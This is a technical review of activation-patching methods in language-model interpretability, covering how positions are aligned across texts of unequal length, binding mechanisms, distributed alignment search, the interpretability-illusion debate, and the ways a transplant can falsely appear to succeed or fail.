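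Adding the marker barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.0% to 79.8% in one model and from 86.9% to 87.2% in the other. This check doesn't cover the padding.

The effect of padding depends on whether the model can attend to it. Software usually hides padding from the model and numbers positions from the first real token, so the padding only makes the indices in the saved arrays match, and the words keep their old distances from one another. If the model can attend to the padding, the positions do match, but one run contains strange tokens that the other lacks. Running the base with and without padding, before any transplant, would show whether those tokens change the answer.

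### Copying only at the last token

Both letter texts end with the same 19 tokens followed by "the". A researcher can find this position by counting from the end of the text, however different the beginnings are.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) is an extreme case, because its source and base texts differ by a whole chain of reasoning. In the source run, the model reasons through a question step by step, and in the base run it answers the same question directly. The experiment copies a vector from any position in the source text into the last position of the base text, so only the destination has to be fixed.

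One drawback is that the final token often holds the relevant information only in later layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version that stops just before the model should name the linguist. The base replaces "linguist" with "actor". Transplants worked at the word "linguist" in early layers and at the final token in late ones, a shift like the one in the rhyming texts. Another drawback is that a late-layer vector from the final token may hold only the next word to write.

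The vector from the last token can also encode any other difference between the texts. Gao and colleagues considered pairing Chinese instructions with English ones, but found that a classifier could easily distinguish the two languages at layers from shallow to deep. They suspected this was due to differences in vocabulary and grammar, and chose a narrower contrast. In the letter pair, the vector from the final "the" might likewise encode the drawer, the lock or the more formal tone of "locked away".

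### Matching positions by role

To use the middle of the text, the researcher needs a rule for which tokens correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes one based on proportion. Its prompts offer rewards at different times, and the amounts and delays take different numbers of tokens. The section headings serve as fixed points, and the positions between them map across in proportion. If a segment runs from a_s to b_s in the source and from a_b to b_b in the base, source position p corresponds to

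q = a_b + (p − a_s) × (b_b − a_b) / (b_s − a_s),

rounded to a whole number.

In the letter pair, let "letter" and "and" be the fixed points, at positions 4 and 10 in the source and 4 and 8 in the base. For "drawer", at position 9, q = 4 + 5 × 4/6 ≈ 7.3, which rounds to 7, the position of its counterpart "desk". But "bottom" also maps to 7, so two source vectors map to the same position. The match is also partly luck, because "drawer" would map to "the" if the source had "away in the drawer at the bottom".

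Matching positions by grammatical role is less arbitrary. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) matched sentences this way in fifteen languages. For number agreement, each template has a subject, a preposition, a second noun and a verb, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". When a role covered several tokens, they pooled the activations over the span and intervened on the pooled vector.

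They replaced only one direction of the activation, which they learned separately for each role and layer. With b and s as the base and source vectors and a as a direction of length 1, the new vector is

b + ((s − b) · a) a.

Each transplant still uses a minimal pair in one language, so it never has to connect two differently built sentences. Only the direction a crosses languages. It is learned on English pairs, for example, and then tested on Italian ones, which makes this a neat way to test whether a finding depends on wording. The directions worked across languages significantly better than in the control conditions, and they transferred best between languages with similar syntax.

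Some sentences still didn't fit. French merges "que" and "il" into "qu'il", so two roles can share one token. Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions for both roles on that token. In one construction, German and Dutch put the verb at the end of the clause, so the researchers left both languages out of the analysis of that position.

Pooling can also weaken an effect. If a span has four tokens and only the last differs between source and base, the average contains a quarter of that difference. Averaging over a whole drug name would have blurred the sharp contrast that Mo and colleagues found between its first and last tokens.

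### Schemas for examples of different lengths

Haklay and colleagues match spans for a different purpose. They want to find the *circuit* for a task, a small part of the network that behaves much like the whole on that task, from many examples that vary in length. For each connection, or *edge*, between components, they estimate how a measure such as the logit difference M would change if the edge carried its value from a second input:

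score ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M.

Here z and z* are the outputs of the component at the start of the edge on the original and second inputs, and ∇M describes how sensitive M is to a change at the other end of the edge. They estimate the scores because testing each edge separately would be too slow. Llama-3-8B, for example, has about 26 million edges on a typical prompt for indirect object identification.

When examples have different lengths, a common shortcut is to add each edge's scores over all positions. But an edge may raise M at one position and lower it at another, and the two scores then cancel. To measure how much this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification twice, once by adding the absolute values of the scores, so that nothing could cancel, and once by first adding the signed scores over positions.

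| Edges compared | Difference between the two rankings | Difference between data subsets (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

The control applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data to show how much the lists vary by chance. Cancellation changed about four times as many of the top 1% of edges as in the control, although roughly 83% of them stayed the same. Adding over positions can also cause the opposite error, ranking edges with small effects at many positions above edges with a large effect at one. In a similar comparison for this problem, 17.5% of the top edges changed, against 3.6% in the control.

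Their solution is a *schema*, a list of labelled spans that every example shares. It works as follows:

1. Divide each prompt into spans in a fixed order, with every token in exactly one span. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "subject".
2. Score the edges between the actual tokens of each prompt.
3. Add up the scores of all copies of an edge that run between the same two spans.
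4. Average these sums over the examples and build the circuit from them.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, convert each span back into that prompt's tokens.

In the letter pair, "on the desk" and "away in the bottom drawer" could both fill a span called "place". Step 3 adds signed scores, so positive and negative effects within a span can still cancel, and the result depends on how the spans are chosen.

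Haklay and colleagues also automated the labelling with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model drafts a schema from each of three groups of five prompts, merges the drafts and tries the result on all fifteen. If the schema fits fewer than 80% of them, the process starts again. Claude then labels every prompt in the dataset, and a program rejects any labelling with missing or misordered spans.

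In the best of three runs for each setting, 92% to 100% of prompts passed this check, and a person agreed with 82% to 100% of the labels. Single runs were less reliable, and in one only 48% of prompts passed. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't meet the required standard. All three models date from 2024, though, and current ones would probably do better.

The schemas also improved when Claude received a list of the tokens that most affected the target model's output. Claude had put all four digits of a starting year into one span without the list, but with it separated the last two digits, as the human-designed schema does. This separation matters because the target model has to compare those two digits with its answer.

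Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and a pronoun task, had prompts of varying length. In one example from the pronoun task, a doctor with too many apples offers some to a nurse, and the model had to say which of them "she" refers to. Haklay and colleagues measured how often a circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. On both tasks, circuits that kept positions separate reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that didn't. Automatic schemas that used the list of important tokens did about as well as human-designed ones.

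These results don't show that a schema makes transplants between unequal texts safe. In indirect object identification, each prompt's second input had the same structure with different names, so length varied between pairs but not within them. In the pronoun task, the researchers used average activations over 16 examples instead of a matched second input. A schema lets a researcher combine results from many pairs, but it doesn't make the two texts in a pair more alike. For example, labelling "away in the bottom drawer" as a place doesn't remove the lock from the source.

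The fixed order also limits which prompts can share a schema. Some prompts for indirect object identification name the recipient first and others name the giver first. Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets, because a single schema would have put both names in one span and mixed their effects.

### Edits by people and language models

Researchers can edit a natural text as lightly as possible instead of aligning two different texts. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) did this in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* to test whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on the same parts of the network as the answer. Two of their three datasets mark the words in each question that matter most for the answer. Yeo et al. edited these words by hand so that a different answer became right, and kept the number of tokens the same. They list this equal-length rule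 as a limitation, because a replacement that keeps the token count the same with one tokeniser may change it with another.

One of their edits is close to ideal. The text describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether we can infer that the room has red curtains. Changing "blue" to "red" in the text changes the answer from no to yes. But it also makes a word in the text match a word in the question, so a transplant might carry over the word match and not the colour of the curtains.

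Another edit is much less clean. The question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" has five options, including "loving couple", "adoption" and "act of sex". Yeo and colleagues changed "parents" to "action". This changes the subject of the question, makes it ungrammatical, and could make more than one option right. If a transplant between these two versions changes the answer, it is hard to say which variable it transferred.

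They do show that replacing words can change a model's answer. On their third dataset, the replacement reversed the model's preference between two answers, while random noise left the two about equally likely. But those pairs came from the dataset's own sensible and nonsensical sentences, so this result doesn't test the hand-made edits. They don't report checking that an edit left all other facts unchanged.

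CEBaB, a 2022 dataset of restaurant reviews, makes it possible to check for some unintended changes. Crowd workers edited reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, and tried to keep the rest the same. Other workers then labelled the aspects in the edited reviews, so the labels can show whether an edit to the food also changed the opinion of the service. They can't show a change in something nobody labelled, such as how long the customer waited or how angry the writer sounds. For example, changing "the soup was excellent" to "the soup was cold" might suggest a slow kitchen even if every worker still rates the service as good.

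There is therefore little evidence that edits to natural text change only the target fact. Researchers can collect more by asking readers about the facts that should stay the same. For the letter pair, they could ask whether Nora went to lunch, whether Sam needs a key and whether Nora was worried about the letter. If answers to the last two differed between the two texts, that would show that the edit changed more than the location.

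Language models can write far more edits, but they may also rephrase parts that should stay fixed. Mo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write one natural question about each real drug, then replaced only the drug's name. The question sounds like something a patient might ask, and the rest of its wording is the same in every version. This works well when the fact is a name, but less well when it affects the grammar of the whole sentence.

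### Transplants between texts that nobody edited

The most natural pair would be two existing texts, such as two news reports that place the same person in different cities. Few researchers seem to have tried to transplant a world state between such texts. In the closest work, researchers transplant a model's representation of a named entity. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) describes several examples. In one, Wang and Xu (2025) replaced the representation of a sentence's subject with one from another prompt, which sometimes asked about a different relation. This had largely the same effect as changing the subject in the text.

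This suggests that the source doesn't always have to match the base word for word. But which landmark a sentence is about is a simpler variable than where a letter is after several events, because the model can recognise a landmark from its name, while the letter's location depends on the rest of the story.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) moves a state that depends on events. Its histories describe objects swapping places, and the transplant copies activations from a history with a different outcome. The model then gave the source's locations for objects whose places differed, but could still report the locations named in the base's first swap. This separates the state from the words that describe it, as a transplant between natural texts would need to do. However, the histories are artificial, and when the model reasoned at length before answering, it could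 work out the original locations from the text again and undo the transplant.

Other recent work on object tracking also uses controlled text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests models on narratives designed to sound natural, but a program generates them from templates with 6 names, 12 objects and 4 locations. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses single-token objects and a single swap, and leaves more natural stories to future work.

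A test on two unedited news reports would need a person to record the relevant facts in each, because no program holds their state. It would also need a question whose hybrid answer differs from the answers to both reports. For example, the base might place a minister in Paris and the source might place the same minister in Rome, while the base also names the host of talks in each city. The question would be who is hosting the minister. If the transplant makes the model name the Rome host, whom only the base mentions, copying the source's answer can't explain it. If it doesn't, the cause could be any of the hundreds of other differences between the two reports.

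## How can a transplant appear to succeed when the state variable was not moved?

In the example of the two news reports, a patched run that produced the Rome host's name would rule out a copied answer, but it wouldn't prove that the transplant had moved the minister's city. If Rome is the second city that each report mentions, the transplanted vector might encode only "the second city", and the model would give the predicted answer even if it had no record of where the minister is.

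A transplant can appear to succeed because it moved a different variable that happened to give the same answer. It may also have moved the answer itself, or created an activation that no ordinary input produces and that changes the output through an unusual mechanism.

### How a model links names to facts

Most stories contain several things of the same kind, such as people or boxes, and a model has to link each one to the right fact, which is called *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, mainly in LLaMA-30B. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The text doesn't name either city, and the model is then asked which city one of them lives in.

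Researchers first copied the activations at a country's name from a source input with different people and countries. When these replaced the activations at the first country's name, the model's answer about the first person changed to the source's country, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. The researchers then altered the model's position information so that the two names swapped places. This hardly changed the answers, so the model wasn't linking a person to a country merely because their names were close together.

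Their explanation is that the model adds a tag to each name and each country. "Alice" and "France" carry the tag for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the tag for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same tag as his name. The activation at country a in pair k is then roughly a sum,

f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag.

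To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first countries from the average for second countries. The countries cancel out, leaving b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. The same method works for the people's names. The table shows how often the model still answered as the text says:

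| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

After either single swap, the model places Alice in Bangkok, even though the added vector contains no information about France or Thailand. Tags from other tasks also worked. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with tags from the capitals task itself, 80% with tags from texts about fruit, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. A transplanted vector that contains such a tag can therefore change which fact the model reports, even if the vector doesn't contain the fact itself.

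### Pairs that separate position, name and pointer

The tags in these experiments follow the order of the pairs, and later studies suggested that models find a bound item by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this view against two alternatives. In a simple version of their design, the base is:

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

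The source is:

"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The answers are "tea" and "pie". The transplant replaces the whole residual stream vector at the last token, and each hypothesis about what the vector carries predicts a different answer:

| What the vector carries | What it finds in the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position, "the second pair" | Joe's pair | jam |
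| A name, "Ann" | Ann's pair | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | the word "pie", in Pete's pair | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

A minimal source would keep the base's list and change only the question, to "What does Ann love?" The transplant would then produce "ale", and so succeed, whether the vector carried the position, the name or the pointer.

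A left-to-right model needs something like this pointer to store an answer. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't include the drink, and the model can't search for a name marked with "tea". But the activation at "tea" can hold a reference back to "Tim", which the model can use when it reaches the question.

### Results with longer lists

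Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups. In most tasks each group had three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question could ask for any of the three. They patched the last token at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

In Gemma-2-2B, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to a group near the start or end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that position pointed to, so the model still had some imprecise position information there.

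In the middle of the list, the name and the pointer had more influence. The pointer mattered most when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the name when it asked for the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then built a formula to predict the patched model's answers. It gives each group i a score:

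Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_name · [i = i_N] + w_pointer · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_N and i_R are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer lead to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the position also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on i_P, and the weights for the name and the pointer depend on i_N and i_R respectively.

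The data covered all 8,000 combinations of the three group numbers, with 150 transplants for each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. They measured fit as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. The full formula averaged 0.95. Position alone averaged 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving all 20 groups the same probability.

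Position alone scores low partly because that version of the model puts all the probability on exactly one group. A position-only version that lets the probability spread to neighbouring groups scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 therefore comes from the imprecision of the position signal, and the name and pointer account for the rest.

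To test whether the result depends on tidy lists, they also put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern in Gemma-2-2B changed little at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the name had less influence and the position signal became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Varying the wording of each group at random didn't change the main findings.

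### Why short lists favoured position

Earlier experiments, including Feng and Steinhardt's, used two or three groups. In such a short list, every group is at an end or next to one, where retrieval by position works well. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20, the influence of position on the middle groups fell steadily.

Short lists also make the rival explanations harder to separate. With two pairs, there are only two possible answers, so the four explanations (position, name, pointer and no effect) can't each predict a different answer. The earlier experiments used questions about only the last item in each group, for which the pointer matters least.

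The boxes stories had the same problem, because local and global removal predict the same answers when each object appears only once. To test state tracking, a researcher can use longer lists, shuffle them between source and base, and report results separately for each position in the list. An average over 20 groups would hide the difference between the ends and the middle of the list.

### When only the answer moves

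In the food and drink pairs, "pie" is both the answer a pointer would produce and the source's own answer. If a patched run gives "pie", the model may have followed a pointer to that word in the base, or the transplant may have supplied the finished answer.

To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a second dataset in which the source's answer doesn't appear in the base. In the example, the source has "Ann loves cod" instead of "Ann loves pie". If the transplant carries the finished answer, the patched run should give "cod". If it carries a pointer, the run should give some other answer, because the base has no "cod" to point to.

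They tested two successive layers of Gemma-2-2B, with questions about the first item in each group:

| Patched layer | Source's answer appears in the base ("pie") | Source's answer is absent from the base ("cod") |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer before retrieval | model often gives the source's answer | model does not give it |
| Next layer | model gives the source's answer | model gives it |

The two layers look alike with the original pairs. Only the second dataset shows that the transplanted vector holds a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer one layer later.

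The later layer also serves as a control. The model output "cod" when the transplant came one layer later, so it can output a word that isn't in its text. Its failure to output "cod" at the earlier layer therefore can't be explained by a general inability to output such words.

The absence of "cod" at the earlier layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because that layer was defined as the last one at which a transplant doesn't copy the answer. The stronger evidence is that transplants at the same layer often produced "pie" when the base contained that word. A separate experiment supports this interpretation, since preventing the last token from attending to the target word in the base stopped the model from giving that word.

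A source answer that is absent from the base is easy to arrange when a variable has many possible values. In the coin story, the source that puts Box 3 in the kitchen works because the base has no kitchen. This is harder when there are only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", so the researcher needs pairs like the shapes example, in which the hybrid prediction differs from the source's answer. In both cases, the researcher has to run the test at every layer the claim covers, because what the vector carries can change between layers.

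### Learning which part of a vector to replace

Transplanting the whole vector moves everything it holds, including the position, the name and the pointer. To move one variable, a researcher has to replace only part of the vector. Networks often store a variable along a direction that mixes many of the vector's entries, and the researcher rarely knows that direction in advance.

*Distributed alignment search* learns the direction from examples. It was introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), and it works as follows:

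1. The researcher prepares many source and base pairs and works out the hybrid prediction for each.
2. The method multiplies each activation h by an invertible matrix W, which gives a vector z = Wh in new coordinates. It reserves some entries of z for the variable.
3. It takes those entries from the source and the rest from the base, converts the result back to the original coordinates, and lets the base run continue.
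4. If the output differs from the hybrid prediction, it adjusts W to bring them closer. The network's own weights never change.
5. After training, the researcher tests W on new pairs.

In one formula, the patched activation is

ĥ = W⁻¹((I − D) W h_base + D W h_source),

where I is the identity matrix and D selects the entries reserved for the variable. If W is a rotation and D selects one entry, this is the same as replacing a single direction, as Boguraev and colleagues did in their study of fifteen languages.

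In its first two experiments, the method perfectly matched parts of a network to the variables under test. One variable was whether two things are equal, and the other was an entailment relation between words. But the part that matched the entailment relation could be broken down into records of which words were present, so a perfect match didn't mean that the network stored only the relation.

The search also rewards *any* change that leads to the predicted output, so a success is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines the extreme case, replacing W with a powerful non-linear function that can, under certain assumptions, match any network to any algorithm. A linear W is much more restricted, but the search can still find a route that the network doesn't normally use.

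### A small network with an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden values. For an input x, the hidden values and the output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The network returns x through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but the output does not depend on it. The value h₂ could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

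The base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, so their hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The source and base differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden vector.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden vector afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
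| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 2·2 + 1 = 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as the patch to h₃, although h₃ still has its old value. h₁ has no effect on the output, but the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the inputs to push h₂ from 0 to 2, a value that no input to this network gives h₂. A search based only on outputs can't distinguish this direction from h₃.

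### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. Their variable was which of the two names comes first. The base might begin "Mary and John went to the store", and the source "John and Mary went to the store", with both continuing "John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" in both. GPT-2 uses the order of the names to find the right one, so moving only the source's name order into the base should make the model answer "John". That answer is wrong for both inputs, so copying the source's answer can't explain a success.

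They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP and another in the residual stream, both around layer 8 at the last token. The hidden layer has 3,072 values, which the MLP compresses to 768. At least 2,304 of the hidden layer's dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, much like h₁ in the small network.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% "John" has the higher logit on average.

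| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the middle row uses the part that the three name-copying heads read.)

If the network uses a direction as a record, the patch should still work after the researcher removes the part of the direction that later steps ignore. The residual stream direction passes this test, and the MLP direction mostly fails it. Replacing the whole MLP vector even made the model slightly more confident in "Mary". Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect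 doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

They call this an *interpretability illusion* and expect it in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because everything the network computes at a position must pass through it. They also recommend testing a learned direction by more than its effect on the output.

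### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that Makelov and colleagues' test can rule out a direction that everyone accepts.

Their example is h₃ in the small network. The output depends only on 2·h₂ + h₃, so the component (0, −0.4, 0.8) of the h₃ direction does not affect it. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ itself appears to be an illusion.

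This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch then produces 5. But the diagonal direction also produces 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also say that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the normal route.

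The reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch, and Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, if a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

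GPT-2 initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would still leave it favouring that name by roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters for a single component, since several components usually contribute to an answer. The MLP patch therefore has a real effect on the model's confidence, but few researchers would consider a 4.2% success rate a discovery.

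Makelov and colleagues reported much higher success rates in a second experiment on factual recall, where a patch could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search could then succeed by finding any direction that produces "Rome", which would again be answer copying. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on new ones.

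Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got similar success rates, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups accept that the method can find the right direction. They disagree about whether a direction that relies on an unused route is a mistake or a finding, and about how often a careful experiment would produce such a direction.

### Activations outside the normal range

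Later work treats the problem as one of activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that partial transplants can easily create them. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r). Copying only the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

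They found such shifts in practice with three methods: distributed alignment search, adding average differences between two classes, and rebuilding activations from learned features.

An unusual activation isn't always a problem. In the small network, setting h₁ to 100 would be very unusual but wouldn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such cases *harmless*, and call a case *pernicious* if the patch activates a hidden pathway, as the diagonal patch does. Whether a case is harmful also depends on the claim the patch is used to support. The diagonal patch is good evidence that changing those values can control the output, but poor evidence that the network normally uses them.

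A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original test misses. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which a patch produces the predicted class in one context but a third, unrelated class in another. They recommend testing each patch in several contexts.

Grant and colleagues also tried to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. For each patch, they averaged natural activations from inputs that already had the intended values, and added a penalty for straying from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without lowering the success rate. But a patch can be close to natural and still use a hidden pathway, and they had no general way to identify the harmful cases.

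### Planting hidden pathways to test the methods

Harmful cases are hard to identify because nobody knows which successful patches in a real network worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but a patch can activate them. Switching them off then shows whether the patch depended on them.

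Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at detecting false successes in every model. Patched vectors that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than those that succeeded genuinely. Checking that a patched vector looks normal is therefore not enough to rule out a false success.

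Liu and Chen then trained distributed alignment search on the altered models. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, excluding one type that is harder to detect. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures show that the search will use a hidden pathway if an easy one exists, but not how common such pathways are, because they designed theirs to have a strong effect.

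A better check is to measure the patch's effects on later parts of the model. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This detected most planted pathways well, but it often failed when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

A related penalty, applied during training, cut the share of successes that relied on the detectable pathways from nearly all to under 5% on the pronoun task in GPT-2. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

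Finally, they applied the check to the original models, with nothing planted. For standard methods, including whole-vector transplants and ordinary distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. But when they prevented the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the resulting successes on the agreement task looked suspicious. A similar restriction in Pythia-6.9B produced 2,232 successes across three tasks, and none looked suspicious.

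These results show that Makelov and colleagues were right that a search guided by outputs can find an unused route. They also give some support to Wu and colleagues, who doubted that this happens often in ordinary experiments. But the low rate doesn't test the prediction Makelov and colleagues made about the hidden layers of MLPs, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, the location that group had recommended as safer. The check would also miss most pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them.

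## How can a transplant appear to fail when the model does use the variable?

A transplant can leave the answer unchanged even when the model uses the variable. The source and base inputs may be a pair that could never have shown an effect, or the transplant may have been made in the wrong place. It makes sense to check the pair first, because that mostly requires only running the model on each input without a transplant.

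### Failures caused by the pair

In the simplest case, the changed fact doesn't affect the answer, as when the cup's location changes but the question is about the lamp. You can catch this by checking that the hybrid answer differs from the base answer.

A transplant can appear to fail if the model answers the question using a different copy of the fact. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Their probes could read a character's trait from the tokens about the *next* character as well as from the character's own. To test whether the model uses this second copy, they replaced the activations on Bob's tokens, at every layer, with activations from a list in which Alice had a different trait. They then asked whether anyone in the list had that trait. Over 200 trials, the transplant had almost no effect.

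Other questions gave a different result. When they swapped two names in the source and asked who came after Alice, transplants at the following characters' tokens shifted the model towards the source's answer. The model also used the traits recorded there to judge whether two neighbouring characters were opposites. They tested this by pushing the activations along a direction, because a transplant would also have carried the finished judgement. The first null result therefore applied to one kind of question, and a researcher who had asked only that question might have concluded that the second copy does nothing.

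A pair can also fail because the model already gets one of the inputs wrong. Researchers can check for this by running both inputs on the task itself, since a correct answer to a direct question about the fact isn't enough. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Qwen3.5-9B correctly reported the starting state in 100 of 160 sequences, but got the final state wrong in 50 of those 100. The 4-billion-parameter version got the final state wrong in 64 of the 104 sequences where it had reported the starting state correctly. If a researcher had kept only the inputs where the model answered the direct question correctly, the model would still have gotten at least half of them wrong on the task before any transplant.

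The source's value may also have no meaning in the base. If the coin is in Box 4 in the source and the base has only three boxes, even a perfect transplant of the location points the model to a box that doesn't exist. A pointer to a word that the base doesn't contain fails in the same way. Bogdan and Lindsey avoided this by swapping two characters instead of introducing a new one, so that every name and trait stayed in the list. An experimenter can test for this problem by building some pairs in which the source's value exists in the base and some in which it doesn't. If the transplant works only on the first kind, the null result on the second isn't evidence either way about whether the model uses the variable.

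### When the margins are too close

The restoration score R divides the change in the margin by the gap between the source and base margins, so it becomes unstable when that gap is tiny. Take ten pairs, nine of them alike:

| Pairs | M_base | M_source | M_patched | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary pairs | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| One pair close to a tie | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.42 | −8 |

The model answers all twenty inputs correctly, so a filter on accuracy keeps the tenth pair. The average R is (9 × 0.8 − 8) / 10 = −0.08, which looks like a complete failure, even though the transplant changed the answer in nine of the ten pairs. In an ordinary pair, the same disturbance of −0.4 would have changed R by only 0.08.

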